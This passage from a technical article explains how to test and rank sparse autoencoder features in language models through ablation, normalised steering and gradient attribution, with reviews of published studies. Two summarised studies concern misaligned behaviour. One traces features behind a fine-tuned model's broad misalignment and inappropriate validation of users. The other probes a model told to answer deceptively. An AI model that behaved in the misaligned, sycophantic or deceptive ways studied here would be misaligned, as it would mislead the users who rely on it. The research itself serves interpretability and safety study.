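The shared threshold worked best. Using it to halve the number of active features per token raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.08. This is an 8% rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Reconstruction error rose along with prediction loss, so the weak activations weren't just noise but mattered for both reconstruction and prediction.

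The success of the shared threshold also slightly favors contribution length. Because the SAE's decoder norms were constrained, a threshold on activation was in effect a threshold on how much a feature writes. Rules that judged each activation relative to the feature's own history did worse. For sorting features, this suggests comparing activations on a common scale instead of dividing each by its feature's maximum. However, the evidence comes from a single small model, and the post's experiment removed weak activations, including those of features that fire strongly elsewhere, rather than weak features as a class.

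Weak features can also add up. If 200 features write mutually perpendicular vectors of length 0.3, their sum has a length of about 4.2, slightly more than feature C in the first example. If some of the vectors point in similar directions, the sum can be longer. Before discarding the weak features, it is therefore worth switching off the whole group at once and comparing the outputs, which takes only one extra run of the model per text.

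## How to test the classes by ablation, steering and gradients

Ablation tests the prediction that removing a feature classed as a driver would change the model's output a lot. Steering tests the prediction that an output-only feature would change the output if it fired more strongly. About 600 features are enough to see whether measured effects rise with the weight percentile.

### An ablation test with 600 features

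1. Choose one pool of varied texts and use it for every feature. Leave out the first token of each text, where the residual stream is unusually long.
2. Compute each live feature's weight percentile, its mean activation when active, and the mean length of its contribution when active.
3. Divide the features into ten equal groups by weight percentile, and divide each group into thirds by activation. Draw 20 features at random from each of the 30 cells.
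4. For each feature, draw eight tokens at random from those on which it fires. Replace features that fire on fewer than eight, and report how many there were.
5. Run the model on each of these tokens with and without the feature's contribution, and compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.
6. Average the eight values for each feature. Compute the rank correlation of this average with weight percentile, with activation and with contribution length.

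This takes at most 9,600 model runs, compared with 1.6 million for a whole dictionary. The features are tested on the same pool of texts, but each is ablated only on tokens where it fires, because ablating it elsewhere changes nothing. A feature's average effect over the whole pool is its average effect on those tokens multiplied by the share of the pool's tokens on which it fires.

If $p$ is the original distribution over the vocabulary and $q$ the distribution after ablation, the KL divergence is

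$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and one other token 20%. If ablation lowers "Paris" to 79%, the KL divergence is 0.0003. If it lowers "Paris" to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.09, about 300 times as large for a drop 20 times as large. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling a small contribution about quadruples it.

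Step 5 subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the original residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses another valid method, which compares the SAE's full reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus one feature. Comparing the reduced reconstruction with the original stream would be a mistake because the difference would also include the SAE's reconstruction error.

Ablating a feature can also change the output on later tokens. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Valentin Noël ablated features at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and measured the output again three tokens later. The later effect was 38% of the immediate one at layer 5, 36% at layer 12, 8% at layer 19 and 2% at layer 24. Adding up the KL divergence over the next few tokens is therefore useful for an SAE in the first half of a model.

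Results from one SAE may not carry over to another, even for the same model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues ablated features that fire on a single vocabulary item, using six models and three SAE families. Removing a feature lowered its token's logit in 178 of 208 layer conditions. But in Llama Scope, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. Ablating one feature at a time understates the importance of information that several features share.

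### Does the weight percentile add anything?

A positive correlation between weight percentile and KL divergence isn't enough to support the heuristic. Features with large decoder weights may simply make longer contributions, in which case contribution length would do the job alone. The partial correlation removes this overlap. With $w$ for the weight percentile, $\ell$ for contribution length, $k$ for KL divergence and $r$ for rank correlation, it is

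$$r_{wk\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{wk} - r_{w\ell}\,r_{\ell k}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{w\ell}^2)(1-r_{\ell k}^2)}}$$

Suppose the weight percentile has a correlation of 0.30 with KL divergence and 0.50 with contribution length, while length has a correlation of 0.60 with KL divergence. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0, so the percentile adds nothing once length is known. With 600 features, chance alone often produces partial correlations between about −0.08 and 0.08.

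A more direct check is to pair each feature in the top tenth by weight percentile with a random feature from the bottom half that fires on the same token and whose contribution is within 10% of the same length, then ablate the two one at a time. If the percentile predicts nothing about a feature's effect beyond what length predicts, the high-percentile feature will have the larger effect in about half of the pairs. Subtracting a random vector of the same length also gives a baseline for the effect of any change of that size.

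Similarly, if the four-cell table is right, drivers and the unnamed features should differ in their effects. Both fire strongly, and only the weight percentile separates them, so if their effects are about equal, the weight cut-off has no use.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues used matched controls for a different selection rule. In one of their tasks, Gemma-2-2B has to learn from examples in the prompt which label goes with which words. They selected nine TopK SAE features that fired on at least 90% of the prompts. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine features with similar firing frequency and average activation left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 sets. Firing frequency and average activation alone therefore don't explain the drop, but this experiment doesn't show that decoder weight does.

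A few features can dominate the averages, so the protocol uses rank correlations. In samples of 300 features from nine Gemma Scope dictionaries, Noël found that the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median and the top 5% of features accounted for 36–73% of the total effect. If you also report averages for each weight group, it helps to recompute them without the feature with the largest effect.

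Noël also shows that correcting for contribution length can reverse a result. He compared the rarest tenth of an SAE's features with a group from an untrained dictionary that fired equally often. The trained features had about 0.7 times the effect of the untrained ones by raw KL divergence, but about 1.7 times after he divided by contribution length. Raw KL divergence measures the effect a feature had, while the corrected value is closer to the effect of its direction. For small contributions, KL divergence grows with the square of length, so dividing by length once removes only part of length's influence. Dividing the square root of the KL divergence by length would remove more.

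### Steering and its trap

Steering can test a feature on tokens where the feature doesn't fire, which ablation can't, so you can use exactly the same tokens for every feature. This makes steering the natural test for output-only features and the fairest one for the weight percentile.

Steering usually adds a fixed multiple of the decoder vector, $x + \alpha d_i$. If decoder norms differ, this makes a larger change for features with longer vectors. Those vectors also tend to have larger top weights, so the experiment would seem to confirm the ranking even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. Ablation doesn't have this problem, since rescaling a feature leaves its contribution unchanged.

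Features B and C from the earlier four-feature example show how much the choice matters. Their decoder vectors have the same shape, with norms of 1.5 and 0.2, and their activations are 0.5 and 20. Taking those activations as their peaks, three ways of steering give pushes of these lengths:

| Vector added | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the decoder vector | 15 | 2 |
| Decoder vector rescaled to length 10 | 10 | 10 |
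| The feature's own peak contribution | 0.75 | 4 |

If KL divergence grows with the square of the push, the first method would make B's effect look about 56 times as large as C's. The second would give B and C the same effect, as it should, because they point in the same direction.

To equalise the push, use

$$x + c\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

with the same $c$ for every feature. A reasonable starting point is 5% of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, repeated at a few other strengths. If the push is too large, almost any vector will disrupt the output, and differences between features disappear. Including random vectors of the same length shows when this happens. It is also worth steering in both directions, since adding and subtracting the same vector may not have opposite effects.

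Equal pushes test only the feature's direction. The third method in the table tests the feature's effect at the greatest strength seen in real text, and rescaling doesn't change its result either. If an output-only feature passes the equal-push test but does little at its own peak, its direction is effective but the model rarely uses it. In SAEs with unit-norm decoder vectors, the first two methods are equivalent, so the trap applies only to other SAEs and to files with unchecked norms.

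### Estimating every ablation from one gradient

A gradient can estimate the effects of ablating every feature at once. Let $M(x)$ be a single-number readout, such as the log-probability of the next token. Ablation replaces $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$. For a small enough change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$M(x - f_i d_i) \approx M(x) - f_i\,\big(d_i\cdot\nabla_x M\big)$$

where $\nabla_x M$ is the gradient of the readout with respect to the residual stream. Moving terms around gives the feature's attribution:

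$$M(x) - M(x - f_i d_i) \approx f_i\,\big(d_i\cdot\nabla_x M\big)$$

This is the earlier product of activation, decoder norm and slope, with the slope now measured. With the variables from the earlier code, and `grad` as a table of gradients with one row per token, the calculation for all live features is one line:

```python
attribution = acts[:, live] * norms[live] * (grad @ W.T)
```

The gradient estimate takes one forward and one backward pass per text, however many features the SAE has. The dot product without the activation estimates the effect of steering, so the same gradient works for both ablation and steering.

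*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* provides the best check of these estimates on SAE features. Guo, Li and Chen tested four combinations of model and SAE, from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For features whose ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of that effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation. The gradient also closely tracked the effects of small steering pushes.

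One of their examples shows why contribution length isn't enough to predict a feature's effect. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. The gradient correctly predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

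They also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary text don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could give identical outputs on every observed text but respond differently to a change in activations that no observed text produces. The same reasoning applies to the decoder weights of an ordinary SAE, because training fits them to the model's activations without using information about how later layers respond.

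### When the gradient gets it wrong

The gradient estimate assumes the slope stays about constant as the feature's contribution goes from full strength to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) lists saturated attention among the cases that attribution misses. Suppose a feature lowers an attention score by 6.9, so that a head gives some token only 0.1% of its attention. Removing the feature would raise that share to about 50%. But the softmax is almost flat at 0.1%, so the gradient estimate is a rise of less than one percentage point.

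The first-order estimate also fails when the readout is KL divergence. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the original residual stream is zero and the estimate is zero for every feature. A logit difference or log-probability works better. A trained model's average loss can cause a similar problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared predicted and measured ablation effects in a two-layer transformer trained with five seeds. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to +0.59, which the paper attributes to the small, noisy gradient near a minimum of the loss.

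Integrated gradients, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) presents as a remedy for locally flat gradients, average the slope along the path instead of measuring it at one end:

$$f_i\int_0^1 d_i\cdot\nabla_x M(x - t f_i d_i)\,dt$$

For a smooth readout this equals the ablation effect exactly, and a computer approximates it with several steps. But each feature has its own path, so one gradient is no longer enough for the whole dictionary.

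In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang (2026) offer a way to find the estimates that need correcting. The leading error for an ablation is $\tfrac{1}{2}f_i^2\,d_i^\top H d_i$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the slope changes as the residual stream changes. They divide the size of this error by the size of the original estimate. A result near zero suggests the estimate is reliable, while a result near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the leading error as a correction takes about three times the compute of an ordinary backward pass, so they recommend it only for suspect components.

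In their tests on five model families with up to 9 billion parameters, most of the error came from the layers after the component. A five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't test the effect of an SAE encoder's nonlinearity. That omission matters little for the ablations described here, which change a feature's contribution after the encoder has computed its activation.

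A practical compromise is to compute gradient attributions for the whole dictionary and compare them with the changes in log-probability measured in the 600-feature ablation test. If the two agree, the gradient scores can replace ablation for the remaining features.

### Gradients against activation in two studies

*Beyond Input Activations* tests GradSAE, which multiplies each activation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it, the same attribution derived above. The researchers averaged this product over the input tokens and kept features with a positive score. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and included only questions the model answered correctly.

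They then removed the highest-scoring features and counted how many answers stayed correct. For comparison, they removed the features with the highest average activation. The main SAE came from Gemma Scope, so average activation equals average contribution length.

| Model and layer | Features removed | Still correct: chosen by activation | Still correct: chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
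| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | half the usual active number | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | half the usual active number | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 25 | about 26 | 65.7% | 48.6% |

At layer 9, removing ten features chosen by GradSAE hurt performance about as much as removing 51 chosen by activation. Of the features chosen by activation, 18% were also in the GradSAE set. With either method, removing low-scoring features left about 98% of answers correct.

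GradSAE has an advantage in this test because it uses the gradient of the same answer that the ablation is meant to disrupt. But an influence ranking is supposed to predict a feature's effect on that answer, and contribution length predicted it much less well than GradSAE did.

The steering results were weaker. The researchers removed the top features for one question and inserted the top features from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. With ten features, this worked in 8.0% of cases for GradSAE and 4.6% for activation. Inserting more features worked less often, probably because the altered reconstruction made the output less coherent.

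At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a similar score to find features behind unwanted behaviour. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, one with the behaviour and one without. For each answer, they computed

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the model's activity at token $t$, $\bar a$ its average over many texts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the answer. This estimates the effect of setting the activity along $d_i$ to its average instead of removing the feature's contribution. Activity from other features that point in similar directions therefore counts too. They averaged the score over tokens and ranked features by the difference between the two answers in each pair.

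The first case study used 35 pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become misaligned more broadly. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs inappropriately. In both, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature and used GPT-5 to grade the results.

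In both studies, more of the attribution-selected features could steer the models towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature ranked first in both. Its highest projected weights are on words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced the largest increase in each behaviour, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation.

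The two methods differ in their data as well as in whether they use gradients or activations. One compared answers from a single model and the other compared two models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, success at steering is a separate test from the gradient used for selection, so it is stronger evidence than another gradient-based score would be.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. The gradient identifies features that could produce an answer. Attribution narrows these to the features that did, because it also requires activation. The heuristic is meant to draw the same distinction, using decoder weights in place of the gradient.

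### The token at which you measure

Many ablation studies measure each feature's effect at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël shows that this makes comparisons between dictionaries unreliable, although it seems reasonable within one dictionary. The strongest token depends on the SAE's encoder, so nearly the same feature in two SAEs can fire most strongly on different tokens. A difference in measured effect may then come from the text rather than the feature.

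To isolate this problem, he trained six SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from the same initial weights, changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the order of the training data. He did the same for Gemma-3-1B. Because the SAEs started from the same weights, feature 500 in one can be matched with feature 500 in the others. Any two SAEs had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-2-2B, choosing at random among the tokens where each feature fires would have given 3.5%.

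Google's Gemma Scope SAEs have the same problem. Across 15 pairs of dictionaries, matched features had the same strongest token 30–48% of the time. Even among features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was at most about 60%. Adding text lowers agreement because there are more candidates for the strongest token.

Noël then split the variance in measured effects into four parts. In an early run with 200 features of Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

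| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between features | 16.9% |
| Differences between SAEs overall | 3.2% |
| SAEs disagreeing about particular features | 12.5% |
| Differences between tokens for the same feature and SAE | 67.4% |

Someone comparing dictionaries would normally attribute the third row to the dictionaries. In later runs, Noël measured the same features twice, first at each SAE's own strongest tokens and then at tokens shared by all six SAEs. On shared tokens, the disagreement fell from 7.6% to 0.0% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B. The 0.0% means the estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

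The correction is to use the same tokens for a feature in every SAE. Noël ranked each feature's tokens by its lowest activation across the six SAEs, to select tokens on which the feature fired clearly in all six. A second rule, which was less likely to favour tokens the SAEs agreed on, also gave 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but left 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B. Both rules exclude features that never fire on the same token in all six SAEs, so the results describe only the more consistent features.

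The last row of the table matters even for a test within one dictionary, because a single token per feature can give a misleading ranking. The protocol therefore draws eight tokens per feature at random. Position in the text, activation strength and activation rank together explained only 0.5% of the variation between a feature's tokens. That analysis was limited to tokens near the top of each feature's activation range, so activation may explain more when weak activations are included.

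### One feature can have many effects

Averaging over tokens gives a more stable score but hides how the effects differ between tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which keeps the full list of logit changes from each ablation to test whether removing the same feature in different texts changes the logits in the same direction.

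The calculation treats each list of changes as a vector, scales it to length 1, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. An average near 1 means the feature affects the same tokens in the same proportions everywhere. A feature with an average of at least 0.8 can count as a "directed ray", a single consistent direction. If a feature fails this test, FEGA checks for looser patterns, such as a few recurring directions or a low-dimensional subspace.

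Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues applied this to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each and up to 64 texts per feature. They compared *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as which country a city is in, with *pointer-like* features, which support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a word.

| | Value-like | Pointer-like and mixed |
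|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |
| Directed rays | 25 | 3 |
| Unresolved or diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No supported pattern | 5,960 | 159 |

Most of the remaining value-like features had some low-dimensional structure. Only about one value-like feature in 400 had effects consistent enough to count as a single direction, though these directed rays are so rare partly because the cut-off is strict. "No supported pattern" means only that no test gave a clear result. The study covers one layer of one model.

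A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects on the vocabulary have little in common even though its role is the same. Ablation always removes a vector along $d_i$. The variation arises in the later layers, so you can't detect it from the decoder weights alone.

A single importance score can lose three kinds of information:

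- **Which tokens change.** A feature that always raises "Paris" and one that raises a different copied word each time can have the same average KL divergence.
- **Whether the effect changes sign.** If removing a feature raises a token's logit by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the signed average is zero. In Noël's data, 46% of ablations raised the probability of the model's original top token.
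- **How much the strength varies.** If a feature's effects in four texts are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10, their average is about 2.5, which describes none of the texts.

The 600-feature test can measure all three with little extra computation, since the ablated runs already produce the logits. For each feature, the results would include the median and range of its KL divergence, the share of ablations that lower the original top token's probability, and the average cosine similarity between its logit changes.

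## What experiments have found about such rankings

No published experiment has tested the weight percentile itself. The best available evidence comes from experiments on scores that use some of the same information, such as the length and direction of decoder vectors, the tokens they promote, and how strongly features fire. These experiments show which of these properties help predict a feature's effects, but they can't confirm or refute the percentile.

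### Decoder length and crowding

The closest relative of the largest decoder weight in these experiments is the decoder norm. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested it as one of 20 to 30 statistics that might reveal in advance how cleanly a feature steers. The test used 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added the decoder vector to the residual stream at the last token of short texts, $x + d_i$, and measured three outcomes:

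- **Effect size** is the length of the list of logit changes, averaged over texts.
- **Stability** is the average cosine similarity between each text's list of logit changes and the mean list, a measure much like FEGA's.
- **Collateral** is the number of features in a later layer's SAE whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

The statistics came in four groups:

- **Geometry:** the decoder norm, the encoder norm, the cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and how crowded the decoder vector is by its neighbours.
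- **Activation:** how often the feature fires, and the mean, spread, maximum and kurtosis of its activation.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features fire alongside it, and how varied they are.
- **Projected weights:** the length of the feature's list of projected weights, its largest absolute entry, and how concentrated the list is.

Duan fitted a linear model to each set of statistics and checked its predictions on features left out of the fit. For collateral, the rank correlations between prediction and measurement were:

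| Statistics used | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Activation magnitude | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Projected weights | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| All except activation magnitude | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The combined set also predicted stability, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.59, but no single group worked well in every model. Geometry predicted collateral best in GPT-2 and was nearly useless in Pythia, while projected weights did the reverse. A fixed rule based on one statistic, such as the weight percentile, would therefore need retesting in each model.

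In three of the four dictionaries, all decoder norms are equal, so they can't predict anything. In the fourth, the Llama dictionary, the norms had a standard deviation of 26% of their mean, and decoder norm had a rank correlation of 0.73 with effect size, 0.41 with collateral and 0.37 with stability.

The 0.73 is weak evidence for ranking features by decoder weight because it mostly reflects the steering trap described earlier. Duan added each decoder vector at its own length, so features with longer vectors got a larger push. The whole geometry group predicted effect size no better than the norm alone (0.73 in both cases). Geometry's correlation with stability fell from 0.37 to 0.15 when Duan removed the part of stability that effect size and activation could explain. Much of the norm's link to stability probably also came from the larger push.

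It is surprising that the Llama norms vary, because He and colleagues describe rescaling the Llama Scope SAEs to unit decoder norms before release. Duan may have loaded a copy that had not been rescaled. Among random unit vectors with Llama's 4,096 entries, the largest weight has a standard deviation of only about 8% of its mean. If the largest weight relative to the norm varies about as little in the real vectors, ranking the features in an unrescaled copy by raw largest weight would nearly match ranking them by norm, and would share most of the norm's correlation with effect size. Normalising the vectors would remove that correlation.

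Crowding is more interesting, because it doesn't depend on a decoder vector's length. It is the average similarity between a decoder vector and its $K$ closest neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g\,\in\,N_K(i)} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_g)\rvert$$

In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia, more crowded features were less stable (correlation −0.36). A plausible reason is that pushing the residual stream along one vector also pushes it along any vector that points in nearly the same direction. Unlike the largest decoder weight, crowding stays the same when the residual stream is rotated.

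The projected weights allow an indirect comparison between a vector's largest entry and its overall length. In a second Llama dictionary, with about 128,000 features, the length of the vector of projected weights had a correlation of 0.59 with effect size, compared with 0.49 for its largest absolute entry. Using only the largest entry lost some information, even though each entry corresponds to a real token. However, effect size is itself the length of a vector of logit changes, which favours overall length in this comparison.

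Duan then used the predictions to select features. In GPT-2, 32 features predicted to be clean averaged a stability of 0.61 on new texts, against 0.54 for 32 predicted to be messy. The features predicted to be clean also caused less collateral relative to their effect size. In Llama, the selection reduced collateral but didn't reliably improve stability. With the larger Llama dictionary, the combined set no longer gave a statistically significant difference in collateral or stability. Predicting side effects from statistics that take little compute seems possible, but the gains are modest and the method changes with the dictionary.

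### Alignment with a direction that matters

The largest decoder weight measures how closely a decoder vector aligns with the nearest axis of the residual stream. One can score features the same way against any other direction $w$, using $\lvert w\cdot d_i\rvert$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with a direction that the model demonstrably uses, so its results show how well a decoder-only score works under more favorable conditions than the percentile has.

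The direction came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity. This probe distinguishes true statements from false ones in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively, showed it factual statements, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from the residual stream flipped 18.1% of the answers.

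They then removed small groups of SAE features instead. Ranking by alignment gave one group, the 16 features with the largest $\lvert w\cdot d_i\rvert$. A second group came from the average absolute gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to each activation. A third contained 16 features that were high on both lists. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
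|---|---|---|
| 16 from an activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 high on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 at random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The best-aligned features flipped 6.8% in the separate comparison with the whole direction. The shared group therefore recovered two-thirds of the whole direction's effect, while the best-aligned group recovered just over a third.

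The best-aligned features had less effect than the shared group even though they wrote more to the residual stream. Removing them took out 13.9% of the stream's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the shared group, but changed the next-token distribution less, with a KL divergence of 0.05 against 0.11. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the shared features had about 13 times the effect per unit of squared length removed.

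**Adding activation.** The most effective selection kept the alignment score but multiplied it by activation. Tiwari and colleagues gave each feature a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights until this sum reproduced the probe's reading:

$$\sum_i a_i\,f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

A small penalty on the total weight lowered most of the weights. Thirty features still had a weight above 0.5, and the researchers removed the 16 with the highest weights. Only three of those were also among the 16 best-aligned features.

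This selection flipped nearly three times as many answers as alignment alone, and almost as many as removing the whole direction. It also moved the probe's reading the most, so the two effects sometimes occur together. Alignment failed when used without activation, which supports using activation in the decoder-weight heuristic, but the results suggest multiplying by it, as contribution length does, instead of setting a separate cut-off.

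**Why the gradient list did badly.** The gradient result seems to contradict the success of GradSAE, but GradSAE also multiplies by activation. Tiwari and colleagues averaged only the slope,

$$\lvert d_i\cdot\nabla_x M\rvert$$

over the statements, so their list can include features that hardly ever fire. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the list can mix features that push towards "True" with ones that push towards "False". Removing them together then partly cancels their effects. The 5.4% is therefore evidence against ranking by slope alone, not against attribution.

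It is less clear why combining two weak lists worked so well. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap keeps features that are both active and aligned, but neither list is based on activation, and the gradient score's correlation with average activation was only 0.07. The overlap may instead select features that affect the answer in the same way, since it requires both alignment with a useful direction and a steep slope.

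Even some of the shared features work against each other. Removing more of the shared features raised the share of flipped answers to 31% at 96 features, but removing all 126 lowered it to 10%. Adding up importance scores would not have predicted this drop, because removing the last 30 features changed some answers back.

These results come from one model, one layer and one task, and the measure favors features whose removal makes "False" more likely. In a run with 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710, so a group of features whose removal makes "True" more likely had only 90 answers to flip and could hardly score well. Removing the shared group changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The shared group's advantage also shrank when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. It then flipped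 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equally large group of features that were high only on the alignment list.

### Features that read and features that write

A decoder vector can project most strongly onto a clear set of tokens without making the model produce them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses two scores to distinguish vectors that make the model produce those tokens from vectors that don't. Both scores are computed from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens with the largest projected weights for a feature.

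The *input score* checks whether these are also the tokens that activate the feature. The researchers took 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires and noted the token with the strongest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\lvert\{t\in T : t\in\ell\}\rvert}{\lvert T\rvert}$$

The *output score* checks whether steering with the feature makes the model predict the listed tokens. The prompt is always "In my experience,". The researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point, and find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

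$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

with and without steering. The output score is the difference:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The rank factor has little effect on the score. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a factor of 0.996. The score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

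This is a fairer test of direction than Duan's because, on a fixed prompt, steering adds a vector of the same length for every feature in a layer. Gemma Scope's decoder vectors all have length 1, and the largest activation in a given SAE doesn't depend on which feature is steered.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B show what the output score adds to a list of projected weights:

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
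|---|---|---|
| Top tokens | variants of "primary" | variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Effect of steering | none, then endless repetition of "school" | fluent sentences about hair |

Both features' projected weights give coherent lists of tokens, so someone who saw only those lists would expect each feature to promote its tokens. Strongly steering with the first feature instead makes the model write as if the previous word had been "primary". This fits the earlier account of Gemma's early layers, where a feature can project onto the current word without promoting it.

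The researchers scored 100 random features in each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were often high and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores were often high and input scores near zero. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, and only a few scored high on both. Steering with these hybrid features often produced words that commonly go with their top token. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" kept producing "lenses".

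An "output feature" in this work is one with a high output score. The heuristic, by contrast, labels a feature "output-only" without measuring its effect on the output. Neither score measures activation strength, so an output feature may fire strongly or weakly on ordinary text. Under the heuristic, the "hair" feature could be a driver, an output-only feature or a weak feature, depending on its largest weight and how often the texts mention hair.

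Filtering features by output score improved steering. The researchers generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing random features made no difference. The filter also raised the average within the later layers alone, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the improvement did not come only from selecting features by depth.

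This test counts the same tokens that the output score uses, so some improvement was almost certain. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is more independent. Its judge rates whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results in Gemma-2-9B:

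| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published AxBench result for SAEs | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The researchers' rerun, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The claimed two- to threefold improvement compares the last row with the first. Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with the researchers' own unfiltered rerun. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, so the filtered score isn't directly comparable with the scores of methods tested on every concept.

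The output score measures a feature's influence much more directly than the weight percentile does, because computing it involves running the model. But it can miss influential features. For example, a feature that raises a listed token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand scores only about 0.001. Features that change many tokens outside their lists, or that act mainly by redirecting attention, can also score low.

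### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

People often choose features for steering because their activations fit a clear description. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model could describe an SAE's features and then predict which texts would activate them, and they scored steering with AxBench.

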